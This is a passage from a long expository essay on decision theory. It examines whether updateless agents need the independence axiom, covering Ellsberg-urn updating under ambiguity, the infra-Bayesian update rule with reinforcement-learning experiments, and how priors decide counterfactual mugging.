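| Boston | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.150 |
| California | 0.3 | 1 | 0.300 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.361 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |

The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta when those are the only options, but Atlanta is the better fallback. Adding the same 80% chance of California to both plans reverses their preference, which violates independence. With these numbers, the reversal occurs when the chance of California exceeds about 8%.

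The violation arises because the couple average each partner's utility over the worlds before multiplying the two averages. If they multiplied the utilities within each world and then averaged, they would be maximising the expected value of a single function, worth 0.10 in Atlanta, 0.15 in Boston and 0.30 in California. Boston would then be the better choice in both cases.

The couple may also strictly prefer tossing a coin between Atlanta and Boston to choosing either city. The toss gives Alice 0.65 and Bob 0.30, for a product of 0.195, which is higher than the product for either city. No expected utility maximiser strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes.

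Suppose a dealer tries to exploit them. They have chosen Atlanta as their fallback, and they learn that Bob did not get the job. The dealer offers to let them switch to Boston for a penny. A couple that conditioned on this news would compare 0.15 with 0.10 and pay. Alice and Bob still compare 0.270 with 0.361, so they refuse. They also won't pay beforehand to prevent themselves from switching, since they know they won't switch.

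They don't need to have made the plan in advance. In another version, Bob has the offer and they have decided to go, but the job loses its funding overnight. They had never compared Atlanta with Boston, so they work out which fallback they would have chosen in advance and move to Atlanta.

The couple need to know which prior to use, and their sense of fairness doesn't determine how far back to go. Before Bob heard about the job, the chance of California may have been well below 8%, and Boston was the better fallback under that earlier prior.

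### One choice and nothing to compare it with

In reply to Garrabrant, Nesov raised a more general difficulty. Axioms such as independence require an agent's choices in different situations to fit together. An updateless agent makes only one choice, the choice of a policy, so there are no other choices for that one to fit with. We could ask what the agent would choose if most policies suddenly became unavailable, but that never happens. On this view, the agent's preference could take any form.

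Nesov thinks a UDT agent gets its utility function from a past in which it updated on its observations. An agent that acts in many situations needs to make its choices consistent, which can lead it to maximise expected utility. If it then becomes updateless, it keeps the utility function but loses the reason for having one. This fits an agent that rewrites itself. Its choice of successor is only as well justified as its reasons for maximising expected utility.

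Nesov finds fault with both expected utility and pure updatelessness. Expected utility depends on unwarranted updating. Some kind of coherence seems to Nesov an important principle for any decision theory, and pure updatelessness does not accommodate it. Nesov therefore thinks that neither can be used to refute the other.

Fallenstein's *Why you must maximize expected utility* (2012) had already considered whether axioms about many choices can bind an agent that makes only one. A perfect reasoner could write down in advance what it would do in every conceivable situation. Its only choice would then be which lookup table to use. People can't do this, so Fallenstein imagines someone with a "genie", a powerful AI that can compare all the tables. The person must give the genie a formula for choosing the best table.

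The person can't visualise the options the genie will find, so the formula has to rank any that might come up. This gives the axioms many hypothetical choices to apply to. It is a good answer for someone designing an agent or looking for general principles to live by, but it has less force for an agent that already knows all its available policies and only needs to pick one.

Fallenstein defends independence with an example in which Omega invites you to bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet still pays $1. There is a 3% chance that Omega has been called away, in which case it will cancel the game and probably send you a book as consolation. If you knew Omega was still there, you would prefer to bet on heads. If you knew it had left, you wouldn't care how you had bet. So you should bet on heads even when you don't know which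 is true.

Fallenstein compares this to a rule about evidence. If one of an experiment's two possible results would make a hypothesis more likely and the other would leave its probability unchanged, you should already think it more likely than you do. Similarly, if one result would make a plan more attractive and the other would make it no less attractive, you should already find it more attractive than you do.

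By this argument, Alice and Bob should plan on Boston. If they knew the offer wasn't coming, they would prefer Boston to Atlanta, and if they knew it was coming, the fallback wouldn't matter. They could answer Hammond by saying that they don't condition when the time comes to act, but that doesn't answer Fallenstein, who compares whole plans before anyone has observed anything.

The couple can reject the premise. The preference they would have "if they knew" there was no offer leaves out California, which they think affects what is fair. Fallenstein's argument no longer requires the agent to condition when it acts, but it still requires judging a plan by imagining each possibility as known and asking what is best there. An updateless agent who finds this natural has a reason to accept independence, but the couple do not find it natural, and the argument gives them no other reason.

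*On The Independence Axiom* objects that Fallenstein's genie stands outside time, while real agents make decisions one after another. But as a commenter pointed out, updateless theories also step outside time. An updateless agent is in much the same position as the genie, so it can't use this objection.

### What belongs in an outcome?

The couple's choices might satisfy independence if we described the outcomes differently. One commenter proposed making the couple's utility depend on whether Bob gets the offer. Living in Atlanta after a failed application would then be a different outcome from living in Atlanta when there was never a job, and could have a different utility.

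To represent the couple's choices with one utility function, the outcome must include how likely the offer was, as well as whether it came. Suppose the chance of California had been 5% instead of 80%. The products would be about 0.140 with Atlanta as the fallback and 0.158 with Boston, so the couple would choose Boston. They make a different choice when the chance is 80%, even though the offer doesn't come in either case.

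Fallenstein discusses a parent who, like Machina's mother, would rather toss a coin than choose which of two children gets a gift. Fallenstein counts a gift decided by a coin toss as a separate outcome, as Gustafsson later did. On this view, the parent can't aim to give each child a 50% chance, because such a chance is not a property of the world. The parent's belief that each child has a 50% chance is a property of the world, but it doesn't seem to be quite what the parent wants either. The parent could be just as unsure whom the children's kindergarten teacher would pick, and still not think that asking her was as fair as tossing a coin.

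Alice and Bob could say they care about having given Bob a real chance. But if every change in the chances creates a new outcome, adding California to a plan changes the plan's other outcomes, so we no longer have the same A and B to compare under independence. The axiom then rules out nothing. *On The Independence Axiom* makes this objection to redescribing Allais's outcomes. If outcomes include only things such as money or lives saved, the axiom does rule out some preferences, but people violate it.

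Fallenstein restricts outcomes to features of the world that don't depend on who is choosing. Suppose two AI systems have the same values, but one controls the stock markets and the other the world's nuclear weapons. If each cares whether *it* could have blown up the Earth, they will come into conflict even though their values match. Fallenstein concludes that a consistent aim must concern the world and not the position of the agent pursuing it. The restriction excludes some redescriptions of outcomes, but it doesn't clearly exclude one that mentions Bob's chances.

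### Could Alice and Bob do better?

Another objection relies on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each partner and the couple as a unit satisfy the four axioms, and that the couple is indifferent between two lotteries whenever both partners are. Harsanyi proved that the couple's utility must then be a weighted sum of the partners' utilities.

If $a$ is Alice's weight and $b$ is Bob's, the couple prefers Boston to Atlanta when

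$$0.3a+0.5b>a+0.1b$$

which means that $b$ must be more than 1.75 times $a$. When the two cities are only fallbacks, both sides shrink to a fifth of their size and the same constant is added to each. The condition is therefore unchanged, and no weights make Boston better alone but Atlanta better as a fallback.

The commenter who raised this point thought that Alice and Bob's rule was a method of bargaining, and that calling it a preference would only confuse people. Economists do know the product rule from John Nash's theory of bargaining. But Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the couple satisfies independence, so it can't show that they should. It does show that, to satisfy the axiom, they would have to stop caring how expected utility is shared between them, except through the fixed weights.

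The same commenter argued that Alice and Bob are passing up a deal that would be better for both. Suppose Bob can make sacrifices that give Alice 2 units of utility for each unit he loses. If the offer doesn't come, they could move to Boston and Bob could give up 0.38. He would then have 0.12 instead of the 0.1 he would get in Atlanta, and Alice would have 1.06 instead of 1.

Garrabrant agrees that if the partners can transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum of their utilities at that rate and compensate whoever loses out. He used the example of choosing where to live because efficient compensation may be impossible for a decision that big. Even without compensation, if the product rule selects a policy, no other policy can give one partner a higher expected utility by the prior and the other no less. Such a policy would have a higher product, provided both partners'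 expected utilities are positive.

Garrabrant thinks it also makes sense for one person to treat her different kinds of preference this way. The case for compensation may be stronger there, since she can often make up for neglecting one aim by giving it more time or money later.

### Arguments that don't begin with an observation

As Easwaran (2014) notes in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, justifications of expected utility theory generally start from an agent's preferences among acts. Leonard Savage's 1954 version derives both probabilities and utilities from such preferences. An act, in his theory, assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. The theory requires that if two acts have the same outcomes whenever some event doesn't happen, the agent's preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared outcomes are.

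This condition, part of the *sure-thing principle*, doesn't refer to time or observations, and it applies to policies as easily as to single actions, so long as the choice of policy doesn't affect the state. But it is another form of independence, and an agent needs a reason to accept it. In Savage's well-known illustration, a businessman is deciding whether to buy a property before an election. He would buy it if he knew one candidate would win, and also if he knew the other would, so he should buy it now. As with Fallenstein's bet, the argument relies on what someone would want if he knew which possibility was true. Savage's formal theory doesn't require an agent to condition before it acts, but the usual reason for accepting the principle relies on imagined conditioning.

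Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, comes closer to what an updateless agent needs. Wald studied rules that assign an action to each result a statistician might observe, which makes them policies. A policy is *admissible* if no other does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. When there are finitely many states and policies, and the agent can randomise among policies, every admissible policy maximises some weighted average of its scores across the states.

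The proof is geometric. Each policy is represented by a point, with one coordinate for its score in each state. Randomising between policies fills in the space between the points, so the available scores form a convex region. An admissible policy lies on the edge of this region, where a flat surface can touch it with the whole region on one side. The slope of that surface gives the weights on the states. The proof doesn't require the agent to condition on observations, only to avoid any policy that another policy beats in some state and at least matches in every other.

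The theorem still doesn't establish that an updateless agent should maximise expected utility under its prior. It assumes utilities within each state, including averages over what might be observed there. It also shows only that some weights fit the chosen policy, and those weights need not be the agent's probabilities.

Alice and Bob illustrate this if we treat them as the two states. With equal weights, Atlanta as a fallback scores 0.44 + 0.82 = 1.26 and Boston scores 1.20, so a weighted sum can explain choosing Atlanta. If Bob's weight is twice Alice's, Boston alone scores 1.3 and Atlanta 1.2, which can explain choosing Boston when there is no job. No single set of weights explains both choices. If Nesov is right that an updateless agent makes a single choice of policy, it may never make the second choice needed to reveal this.

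Long-run arguments also avoid conditioning. *On The Independence Axiom* describes one that Stuart Armstrong made in 2009. Suppose an agent will face many independent gambles whose results add up, each equally likely to win $3 or lose $1. One gamble has an average gain of $1 and a standard deviation of $2, so the result is mostly luck. Ten thousand of them together have an average gain of $10,000 and a standard deviation of $200. Armstrong concluded that even an agent that rejects the independence axiom should judge gambles by their averages if it isn't fond of risk and expects to face many gambles of limited variance.

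This reasoning suits an agent that chooses a policy for its whole life, because it considers all the gambles together. But the reasoning doesn't cover a single choice with very large stakes, such as whether to take the box with the bomb, and it fails when gains and losses multiply instead of adding up.

One commenter asked whether AI systems that satisfy independence would gradually gain control of more resources in a free market than those that don't. Another replied that this depends on how we measure success, because agents will do well if we measure what they maximise, whether that is the expected value of their resources or something else.

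### The argument from growth

*On The Independence Axiom*, a March 2026 essay by the LessWrong user Ihor, begins with what happens when results multiply. It compares the independence axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before discovering that geometry can be consistent without it. Ihor thinks that Garrabrant's argument and *ergodicity economics*, a programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters, separately lead to the conclusion that agents don't need to satisfy the axiom.

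Ergodicity economists recommend looking at how one person's wealth grows over time instead of averaging over many possible people. Suppose each round of a game increases the stake by 50% or reduces it by 40%, with equal probability. Someone who stakes everything gains 5% per round on average, so $100 has an expected value of about $265 after 20 rounds. But a win and a loss together multiply her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so after ten of each she has about $35. If she instead stakes a quarter of her money each time, the fraction that gives the fastest long-run growth, a win and a loss together multiply her money by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, and after ten of each she has about $113.

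According to Ihor, an agent should value money logarithmically when gambles combine by multiplication and linearly when they combine by addition. A background gamble could then reverse the agent's preference between two options, depending on how it combines with them, which would violate the independence axiom.

Commenters pointed out that someone who always maximises the expected logarithm of her final wealth also stakes a quarter in this game. She satisfies independence, and when circumstances change, she changes her strategy but not her preferences. Ihor answered that the theories differ when gambles are additive, because ergodicity economics then ignores risk. A commenter replied that her utility is also nearly linear over small additive gambles, and that anyone who ignored the risk of a gamble large enough to ruin them would sacrifice growth.

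Another commenter noted that agents that satisfy independence also stick to their plans. To connect ergodicity economics with updateless choice, Ihor would need a case where the agent follows its plan even though it would choose differently if it evaluated its remaining options afresh, but the essay contains none. The essay also defends Allais's choices on the grounds that a large safety net makes it reasonable to take more risk. But in Allais's original problem people do the reverse, choosing the safe option when both options share an 89% chance of $1 million and the risky one when both share an 89% chance of nothing.

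Economists have made similar complaints about the programme. Matt Ford, an economics researcher at Oxford, says that much of its literature wrongly treats expected utility as suitable only for static problems. Eleven authors replied to an earlier critical paper in *Econ Journal Watch*, and the critics maintained in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* that the reply had not answered their criticism. Whoever is right, the programme gives Garrabrant little support if an ordinary logarithmic utility function can reproduce its best-known advice.

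Ihor also lists theories of choice that relax independence, and takes the fact that there are so many as a sign that the axiom is too strong. Thornley replied that two of the best known, rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory, were meant to describe how people choose, not how they should, though the philosopher Lara Buchak does defend a rank-dependent theory as a standard of rationality. Allais's choices violate independence, so anyone who wants to model them has to relax it, and it isn't surprising that several theories do.

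Dai wrote in reply to the essay that UDT came partly from asking what to do without the independence axiom. As far as Dai knows, nobody has found a replacement for UDT's placeholder rule for uncertainty about mathematics.

### Lacking a reason for and having a reason against

One commenter thought Ihor had shown that an agent can give up separability without being exploited by a dealer, but had not shown that it should. The same distinction applies to Garrabrant's argument. If an argument for expected utility depends on conditioning, an updateless agent can reject the argument, but that doesn't make expected utility wrong. Garrabrant has called utility theory a theoretical mistake, but he says he is confident only that anyone persuaded by the usual style of argument for independence should also be persuaded to update, and so to give up reflective stability.

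Reflective stability doesn't favour either side. An updateless agent that ranks policies by expected utility doesn't want to replace its procedure, since no successor with a different policy would score better. The same is true of an updateless couple that rank policies by the product.

An agent has reason not to maximise expected utility only if it has a preference that it still endorses after seeing that the preference violates independence. Alice and Bob have such a preference if they still think Atlanta is fair after considering Fallenstein's argument and finding no way to compensate each other. The commuter with the umbrella has no such preference, because she cares how dry she is in each world and her comfort in one doesn't change what she wants in another. She can rank her policies by expected utility because that is how she values them.

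## Can an agent revise its beliefs and still count ruled-out worlds?

The commuter could put the chance of rain at 0.4, but sometimes an agent has no good reason to settle on one number and knows only that a probability lies within some range. Economists have developed several methods for such an agent to respond to an observation. Some of these methods, and another from AI alignment research, let the agent revise its beliefs while the ruled-out worlds still affect its choice.

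### A ball that isn't yellow

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices about urns with partly unknown contents. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. An organiser will draw one ball, and the agent can choose between two bets, each with a prize of $90. One pays if the ball is red or yellow, and the other pays if it is black or yellow.

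The agent values each bet at its lowest expected payoff under any possible proportion of black to yellow balls. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published axioms for such preferences in 1989. "Black or yellow" wins on 60 balls whatever the proportion, so its chance of winning is 2/3 and it is worth $60. "Red or yellow" wins on only 30 balls if none are yellow, so its worst case is a 1/3 chance of winning, worth $30. The agent therefore chooses "black or yellow".

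The organiser draws a ball, announces that it isn't yellow, and lets the agent switch bets. If there are $n$ black balls, conditioning gives

$$P(\text{red}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{30}{30+n},\qquad P(\text{black}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{n}{30+n}$$

Depending on $n$, the chance of red is now anywhere from 1/3 to 1, and the chance of black from 0 to 2/3. The worst case is $30 for red and $0 for black, so the agent switches to red. Both bets would have paid the same on a yellow ball, yet learning that the ball isn't yellow has reversed the agent's preference.

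The reversal happens because the agent still worries that the urn has no black balls, but no longer takes into account that such an urn would have 60 yellow balls, and that "black or yellow" would have won on any of them. Conditioning each proportion separately also ignores how likely each one made the announcement. The chance that the ball wouldn't be yellow was only 1/3 if the urn had no black balls, but 1 if it had 60.

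An agent that foresees the reversal will pay up to $30 to avoid hearing the announcement, because hearing it would lead the agent to choose "red or yellow", which it now values at $30, over a bet it now values at $60. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, point out that an agent must keep to its plans to ensure that information never has negative value for it.

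The same thing can happen to a government advised by a panel of experts. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) replaces the colours with low, medium and high sensitivity of the climate to carbon dioxide. The experts agree that the chance of low sensitivity is 1/3 but disagree about how the remaining 2/3 is split between medium and high. A government that judges each policy by the expert most pessimistic about it may choose one policy today and prefer the other once it learns that sensitivity isn't high.

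### Ghirardato's theorem

Hammond's argument began with lotteries whose probabilities the agent already knew. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, proved a related result that derives the probabilities from the agent's preferences. As in Savage's theory, the agent ranks acts. It has one ranking before it learns anything and another for each event it might learn about.

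Dynamic consistency requires that if the agent would like in advance to replace act $g$ with act $f$ only in the states where event $A$ happens, it prefers $f$ to $g$ after learning that $A$ has happened. Separability requires that, after learning this, the agent is indifferent between acts that differ only in states where $A$ doesn't happen. As in Hammond's argument, the agent must also value a plan only by the outcome it gives in each state. Together with some standard conditions on preferences, these assumptions imply that the agent maximises expected utility with a single set of probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule.

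The urn shows how the assumptions exclude worst-case preferences. If a yellow ball pays nothing, the agent prefers a bet on red, worth $30, to a bet on black, which is worth nothing in the worst case. If a yellow ball pays $90 with either bet, the agent prefers black. After the announcement, the same two options remain in both problems, so separability requires the agent to choose the same one in both. Dynamic consistency then requires its advance choices to match too, but it chooses red in the first problem and black in the second. No single probability distribution could explain these choices either, because red would have to be more likely than black in the first problem and less likely in the second.

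*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) proves that an agent that maximises expected utility and keeps to its plans always behaves as if it updated by Bayes' rule on signals from some source, though it may be wrong about how the source works. For example, a commuter who thinks an 80% accurate forecast is 95% accurate will misjudge the weather but still carry out her plans.

### Accepting the reversal, or changing the starting point

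An agent with worst-case preferences could keep separability and accept that it will sometimes abandon its plans. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) takes this approach. Ghirardato and two co-authors defend the approach in a passage that Bastianello and colleagues quote. They argue that after the announcement, an agent might reasonably find a bet on red less ambiguous than a bet on black. They think the agent should have to follow its plans only in comparisons that ambiguity doesn't affect.

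This explains why the agent wants red now, but it doesn't make the agent's willingness to pay $30 for ignorance any more attractive. However, people do behave inconsistently in such problems. According to Kovach's *Conservative Updating* (2021), a 2012 experiment modelled on Ellsberg's found violations of both dynamic consistency and separability. These violations were more common among people who disliked ambiguity, but others committed them too.

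Another option is to change the agent's initial beliefs so that no conflict arises. Bastianello and colleagues do this by adding experts to the panel. Each new expert takes the probability of "not yellow" from one existing expert and the chances of red and black after "not yellow" from another. Economists call a set of experts that contains all such combinations *rectangular*. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that worst-case preferences are dynamically consistent when the set is rectangular for the information the agent will receive.

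In the urn, one existing expert thinks there are no yellow balls, and another thinks there are no black ones. Combining them produces an expert who is certain that the ball will be red, although everyone knows that only 30 of the 90 balls are red. "Black or yellow" is now worth nothing in the worst case. The agent prefers "red or yellow" from the beginning, so it has no preference to reverse. But it also prefers a bet on red alone, which wins on 30 balls, to "black or yellow", which wins on 60. Bastianello and colleagues see this as a response to the extra ambiguity that the announcement will create. That seems a lot to give up for consistency, because the agent has to disregard the one thing it knew about the better bet, which is that 60 balls win.

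### Letting the update depend on the problem

Hanany and Klibanoff leave the initial beliefs unchanged and give up separability. After an observation, their agent keeps only some of its initial probabilities and conditions those. In the urn example, it can keep every proportion under which its planned bet is still at least as good as the alternative.

If yellow pays $90, the plan is to bet on black, so the agent keeps only the proportions with at least 30 black balls. Among these, the chance of black after the announcement is at least 1/2. In the worst case, black is worth $45 and red $30, so the agent stays with black. If yellow pays nothing, the plan is to bet on red, so the agent keeps only the proportions with at most 30 black balls. In the worst case, red is then worth $45 and black nothing, so the agent stays with red.

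The agent could keep to both plans by assuming that there are exactly 30 black balls. To show that assuming a fixed proportion does not always work, Hanany and Klibanoff add an option that pays the same on red as on black. Suppose it pays $54 on either colour, and on yellow it pays the same as the other bets. In advance, this option is worse than the planned bet in both problems. After the announcement, it pays $54 for certain. To stay with black, the agent must now think the chance of black is at least 0.6, which requires at least 45 black balls. To stay with red in the other problem, it must assume there are at most 20, so no single proportion works for both problems.

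Hanany and Klibanoff prove that an agent with worst-case preferences can keep its plans, and still have an ordinary set of probabilities as its updated beliefs, only if the update depends on which options were available. An expected utility maximiser can use Bayes' rule whatever the options were. In *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (2009), they extend the approach to other ambiguity-averse preferences. With Erez Marom, they later published algorithms for carrying out the updates (2011).

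One objection is that the prize for a yellow ball is not evidence about how many black balls there are. If the updated set describes what the evidence supports, it shouldn't change with the prize. The objection doesn't apply if the set only describes how the agent will choose, but then the agent needs a separate account of what it believes about the urn.

After the announcement, the agent also no longer strictly prefers its plan, though it has no reason to depart from it. In advance, it valued "black or yellow" at $60 and a coin toss between the two bets at $45. If it keeps every proportion with at least 30 black balls, black and the coin toss are both worth $45 after the announcement. Hanany and Klibanoff show that a rule of their kind can't always preserve strict preferences, or the agent's ranking of the plans it didn't choose.

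### Weight in the wrong place

An agent that leaves some probability on the ruled-out worlds can fail to act on what it has learned, even though this approach might seem simpler. Kovach studies an agent whose new beliefs are an average of its old ones and those given by Bayes' rule. Suppose it favours coal but accepts that alternative energy would be better if the climate is changing. After learning that the climate is changing, it may still prefer coal because its old beliefs still carry weight.

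This agent violates both separability and dynamic consistency. When it compares the two energy sources, it imagines using each one in the ruled-out worlds too, even though it may have planned to do something else there. Considering ruled-out worlds helps an agent keep to its plan only if it remembers what it planned to do in them.

### The infra-Bayesian update

In 2020, AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel published an update rule that lets an agent revise its beliefs and still count ruled-out worlds. The rule is part of *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory they designed for agents whose surroundings are too complex for them to describe exactly. A hypothesis can assign probabilities to some features of the world and leave others open, and the agent judges each policy by its worst case among the open possibilities.

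Each possibility has a measure $m$ and a constant $b$. The measure puts a weight on every outcome, like a probability distribution, but the weights needn't sum to one. The constant is utility that the agent's present choice can't change. If a policy leads to payoffs $f$, its value is the weighted sum of the payoffs plus the constant, or $m(f)+b$. At the start, $m$ is an ordinary probability distribution and $b$ is zero.

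When the agent makes an observation, it removes the weight that $m$ gave to the ruled-out worlds and doesn't rescale what is left. It then works out how much those worlds were contributing to the expected payoff of its plan and adds that amount to the constant. In the notation of Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, slightly simplified, the update is

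$$(m,\,b)\ \mapsto\ \big(m L,\ b+m((1-L)\,g)\big)$$

Here $L$ is 1 in the worlds that fit the observation and 0 in the others, and $g$ is the payoff of the agent's plan.

Suppose a yellow ball pays $90 with either bet. If there are $n$ black balls, the ruled-out worlds contributed $(60-n)/90$ of the $90 prize, so the constant is $60-n$ dollars. The table shows three of the possible proportions after the announcement.

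| Black balls | Weight on red | Weight on black | Constant | Value of a bet on red | Value of a bet on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30/90 | 0 | $60 | $90 | $60 |
| 30 | 30/90 | 30/90 | $30 | $60 | $60 |
| 60 | 30/90 | 60/90 | $0 | $30 | $60 |

The worst case is $30 for red and $60 for black, as before the draw, so the agent keeps its bet on black. An urn with no black balls no longer counts against black, because that urn's constant includes the $60 its yellow balls were worth. If yellow pays nothing, all the constants stay at zero. The worst case is then $30 for red and nothing for black, so the agent keeps its bet on red.

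For an agent with only one probability distribution, the constant adds the same amount to every option, so it cancels and the update gives the same choices as Bayes' rule. With several distributions, the constants differ and affect which distribution is the worst case. They play the same role as the chance of California in Alice and Bob's decision. Machina's rule also keeps the forgone branches in the calculation, but here the agent needs only one number for each possibility.

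The constants also let the update avoid Hanany and Klibanoff's negative results, which apply to rules that must return an ordinary set of probabilities. Because this update returns measures with constants attached, it preserves the agent's whole ranking of what to do next, including strict preferences.

A final step subtracts the same amount from every constant, then divides all the measures and constants by the same number. This can't change which option is best. The divisor resembles the probability of the observation, but it depends on what yellow pays. It is 1 when yellow pays the full prize and 1/3 when yellow pays nothing. The divisor reflects the agent's concern rather than its belief, because it measures how much is still at stake in the remaining worlds.

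### Adding a predictor

In the urn, the agent's choice after the announcement can't affect what it would have won if the ball had been yellow. In counterfactual mugging, the payoff after heads depends on what the agent does after tails, so the constant can't be a single fixed amount. Kosoy and Appel therefore give the agent one hypothesis for each prediction Omega might have made, and stipulate an enormous reward if the agent contradicts the prediction. An agent that looks only at the worst case will then ignore any hypothesis whose prediction it would contradict.

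After tails, the constant is 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 if Omega predicted "pay" and zero if it predicted "refuse". Paying yields $5,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 if Omega predicted "pay" and the enormous reward if it predicted "refuse", so its worst case is $4,950. Refusing yields the enormous reward if Omega predicted "pay" and nothing if it predicted "refuse", so its worst case is zero. The agent therefore pays, although its measures give no weight to heads.

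This device works because a wrongly predicted agent has an even chance of reaching tails and proving Omega wrong. It fails for Parfit's hitchhiker if the driver leaves behind everyone she expects not to pay. A hitchhiker she misjudges dies in the desert before he can prove her wrong, so his worst case is death even if his policy is to pay. Paying can still be the best policy under the theory if each whole policy comes with its own description of what would happen, but then someone must specify how the prediction depends on the policy, as in the program Env.

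### Experiments with learning agents

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues reported the first working infra-Bayesian agent for reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). Their agent stores a finite set of measures, each paired with a constant. At each step, it calculates the worst-case value of each policy on a list, acts on the policy with the highest such value, and then updates the set.

Most of the tests use *bandits*, in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of two arms and each arm pays out with some probability. The researchers first compared the agent, using a single measure, with an ordinary Bayesian agent on four bandits. The two behaved identically, as the theory predicts.

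In another test, the probability of a payout could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. Bayesian agents certain of a particular pair of probabilities could choose the first arm and average only 0.3. The comparison depends on those priors, since a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

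The most informative test added a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in "risky" worlds the first arm sometimes lost the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents did, and in some runs their estimate was badly wrong. Regret is how much less an agent earns than it would under the best policy if it knew which world it was in.

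| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action that looked best. A version that explored more did almost as badly with the wrong prior, with a median regret of 595.2. Caution therefore protected the agent from a bad prior, but when most worlds were safe, the cautious agent had about a hundred times as much regret as an agent with a good prior.

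The researchers also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. Taking only the opaque box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent chose correctly on both sides of that threshold. But it already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and it observed nothing before choosing. Aryal and colleagues note that there was nothing to learn and that the measures didn't change. The test shows that the agent can evaluate policies when a predictor responds to them, but not whether it keeps to a plan after an observation.

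The trap test does involve updating, but it doesn't compare against an agent that conditions each possibility separately and then chooses by the worst case. That agent would be just as cautious and would lack only the constants that account for ruled-out worlds. Without it, the results can't show how much of the benefit comes from remembering those worlds and how much from pessimism. Repeating the urn problem with both agents would separate the two effects, because one agent would switch to red and the other would stay with black.

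### What the agent has to remember

An agent that keeps its plan has to know what a yellow ball would have paid before it can choose between red and black after the announcement. If that prize was $y$ dollars, then in the worst case a bet on red is still worth 30 dollars and a bet on black is worth $2y/3$ dollars. The agent should choose black if $y$ is more than 45 and red if it is less. Two agents with the same evidence about the urn and the same bets can therefore be right to choose differently, if yellow would have paid them different amounts.

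Hanany and Klibanoff's agent also has to remember the other options it had. The infra-Bayesian agent can reduce each possibility's past to a constant, but it must know its goals when it calculates that constant. If it later discovers that it was wrong about the yellow prize, it can't correct the mistake from the constant alone.

The agent also has to know what it would have done after a different observation. Suppose it sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". On one hypothesis, it gets $100 for naming the side that landed. On the other, if the coin lands tails it gets $50 whatever it says, and if the coin lands heads it gets $100 for saying "tails" and nothing for saying "heads". The agent judges each policy by the hypothesis under which that policy does worse.

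Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent would have said "tails" after tails, its constants are $50 on the first hypothesis and $25 on the second. Saying "heads" is then worth $100 and $25, and saying "tails" is worth $50 and $75, so it should say "tails". If it would have said "heads" after tails, the constants are $0 and $25. Saying "heads" is then worth $50 and $25, and saying "tails" is worth $0 and $75, so it should say "heads".

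The first pattern guarantees $50, and the second only $25. An agent that expects to follow the second pattern will find no reason to leave it after seeing heads, much like the two copies that both press the first button. The update can preserve a good plan, but the agent still has to find one by comparing whole policies.

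## How much knowledge should an updateless agent set aside?

To compare whole policies, an agent needs a prior, and in counterfactual mugging the prior can decide the matter. If $h$ is the prior probability of heads, a policy of paying Omega after tails is worth

$$10{,}000h-100(1-h)$$

dollars. This is positive only if $h$ is more than 100/10,100, or 1/101.

Suppose one updateless agent thinks the coin is fair, and another thinks it is weighted so that heads has a 1 in 200 chance. A policy of paying loses $49.50 on average under the second agent's prior. Both agents see the coin land tails, but the first pays $100 and the second keeps its money. Two updateful agents would both assign heads zero probability after seeing tails and refuse to pay, however much they disagreed before the toss.

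The updateless agents could settle some disagreements by testing the coin beforehand, because a policy can make payment depend on the result of a test. But if they still disagree about the chance of heads after taking every test into account, seeing the coin land won't resolve their disagreement.

### Beings that reward the opposite

The agent's prior must also assign probabilities to beings it never meets. One such being is No-mega, which rewards those who would refuse Omega. Refusing is the better policy if No-mega's prior probability is above about a third. One reply is that this changes the expected values but not the method. An agent with good reason to expect No-mega should refuse Omega, just as the commuter should leave her umbrella at home if rain is unlikely enough.

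Another reply, in the discussion under *Counterfactual Mugging*, is that for every No-mega we can imagine a being that does the reverse. If the agent is equally likely to meet either being, their rewards cancel, and paying is better as long as there is some chance of meeting Omega. But a prior need not give the two beings equal weight.

The comparison with the commuter is also limited because the radio can correct a poor prior about the weather, whereas meeting Omega does not reduce the weight an updateless agent gives to No-mega. Demski gives the example of an agent whose prior assigns a 50% chance to living among lizards who richly reward anyone with an updateful policy. The agent finds itself on Earth, where there are no such lizards, and still refuses Omega for the sake of the reward they would have given it.

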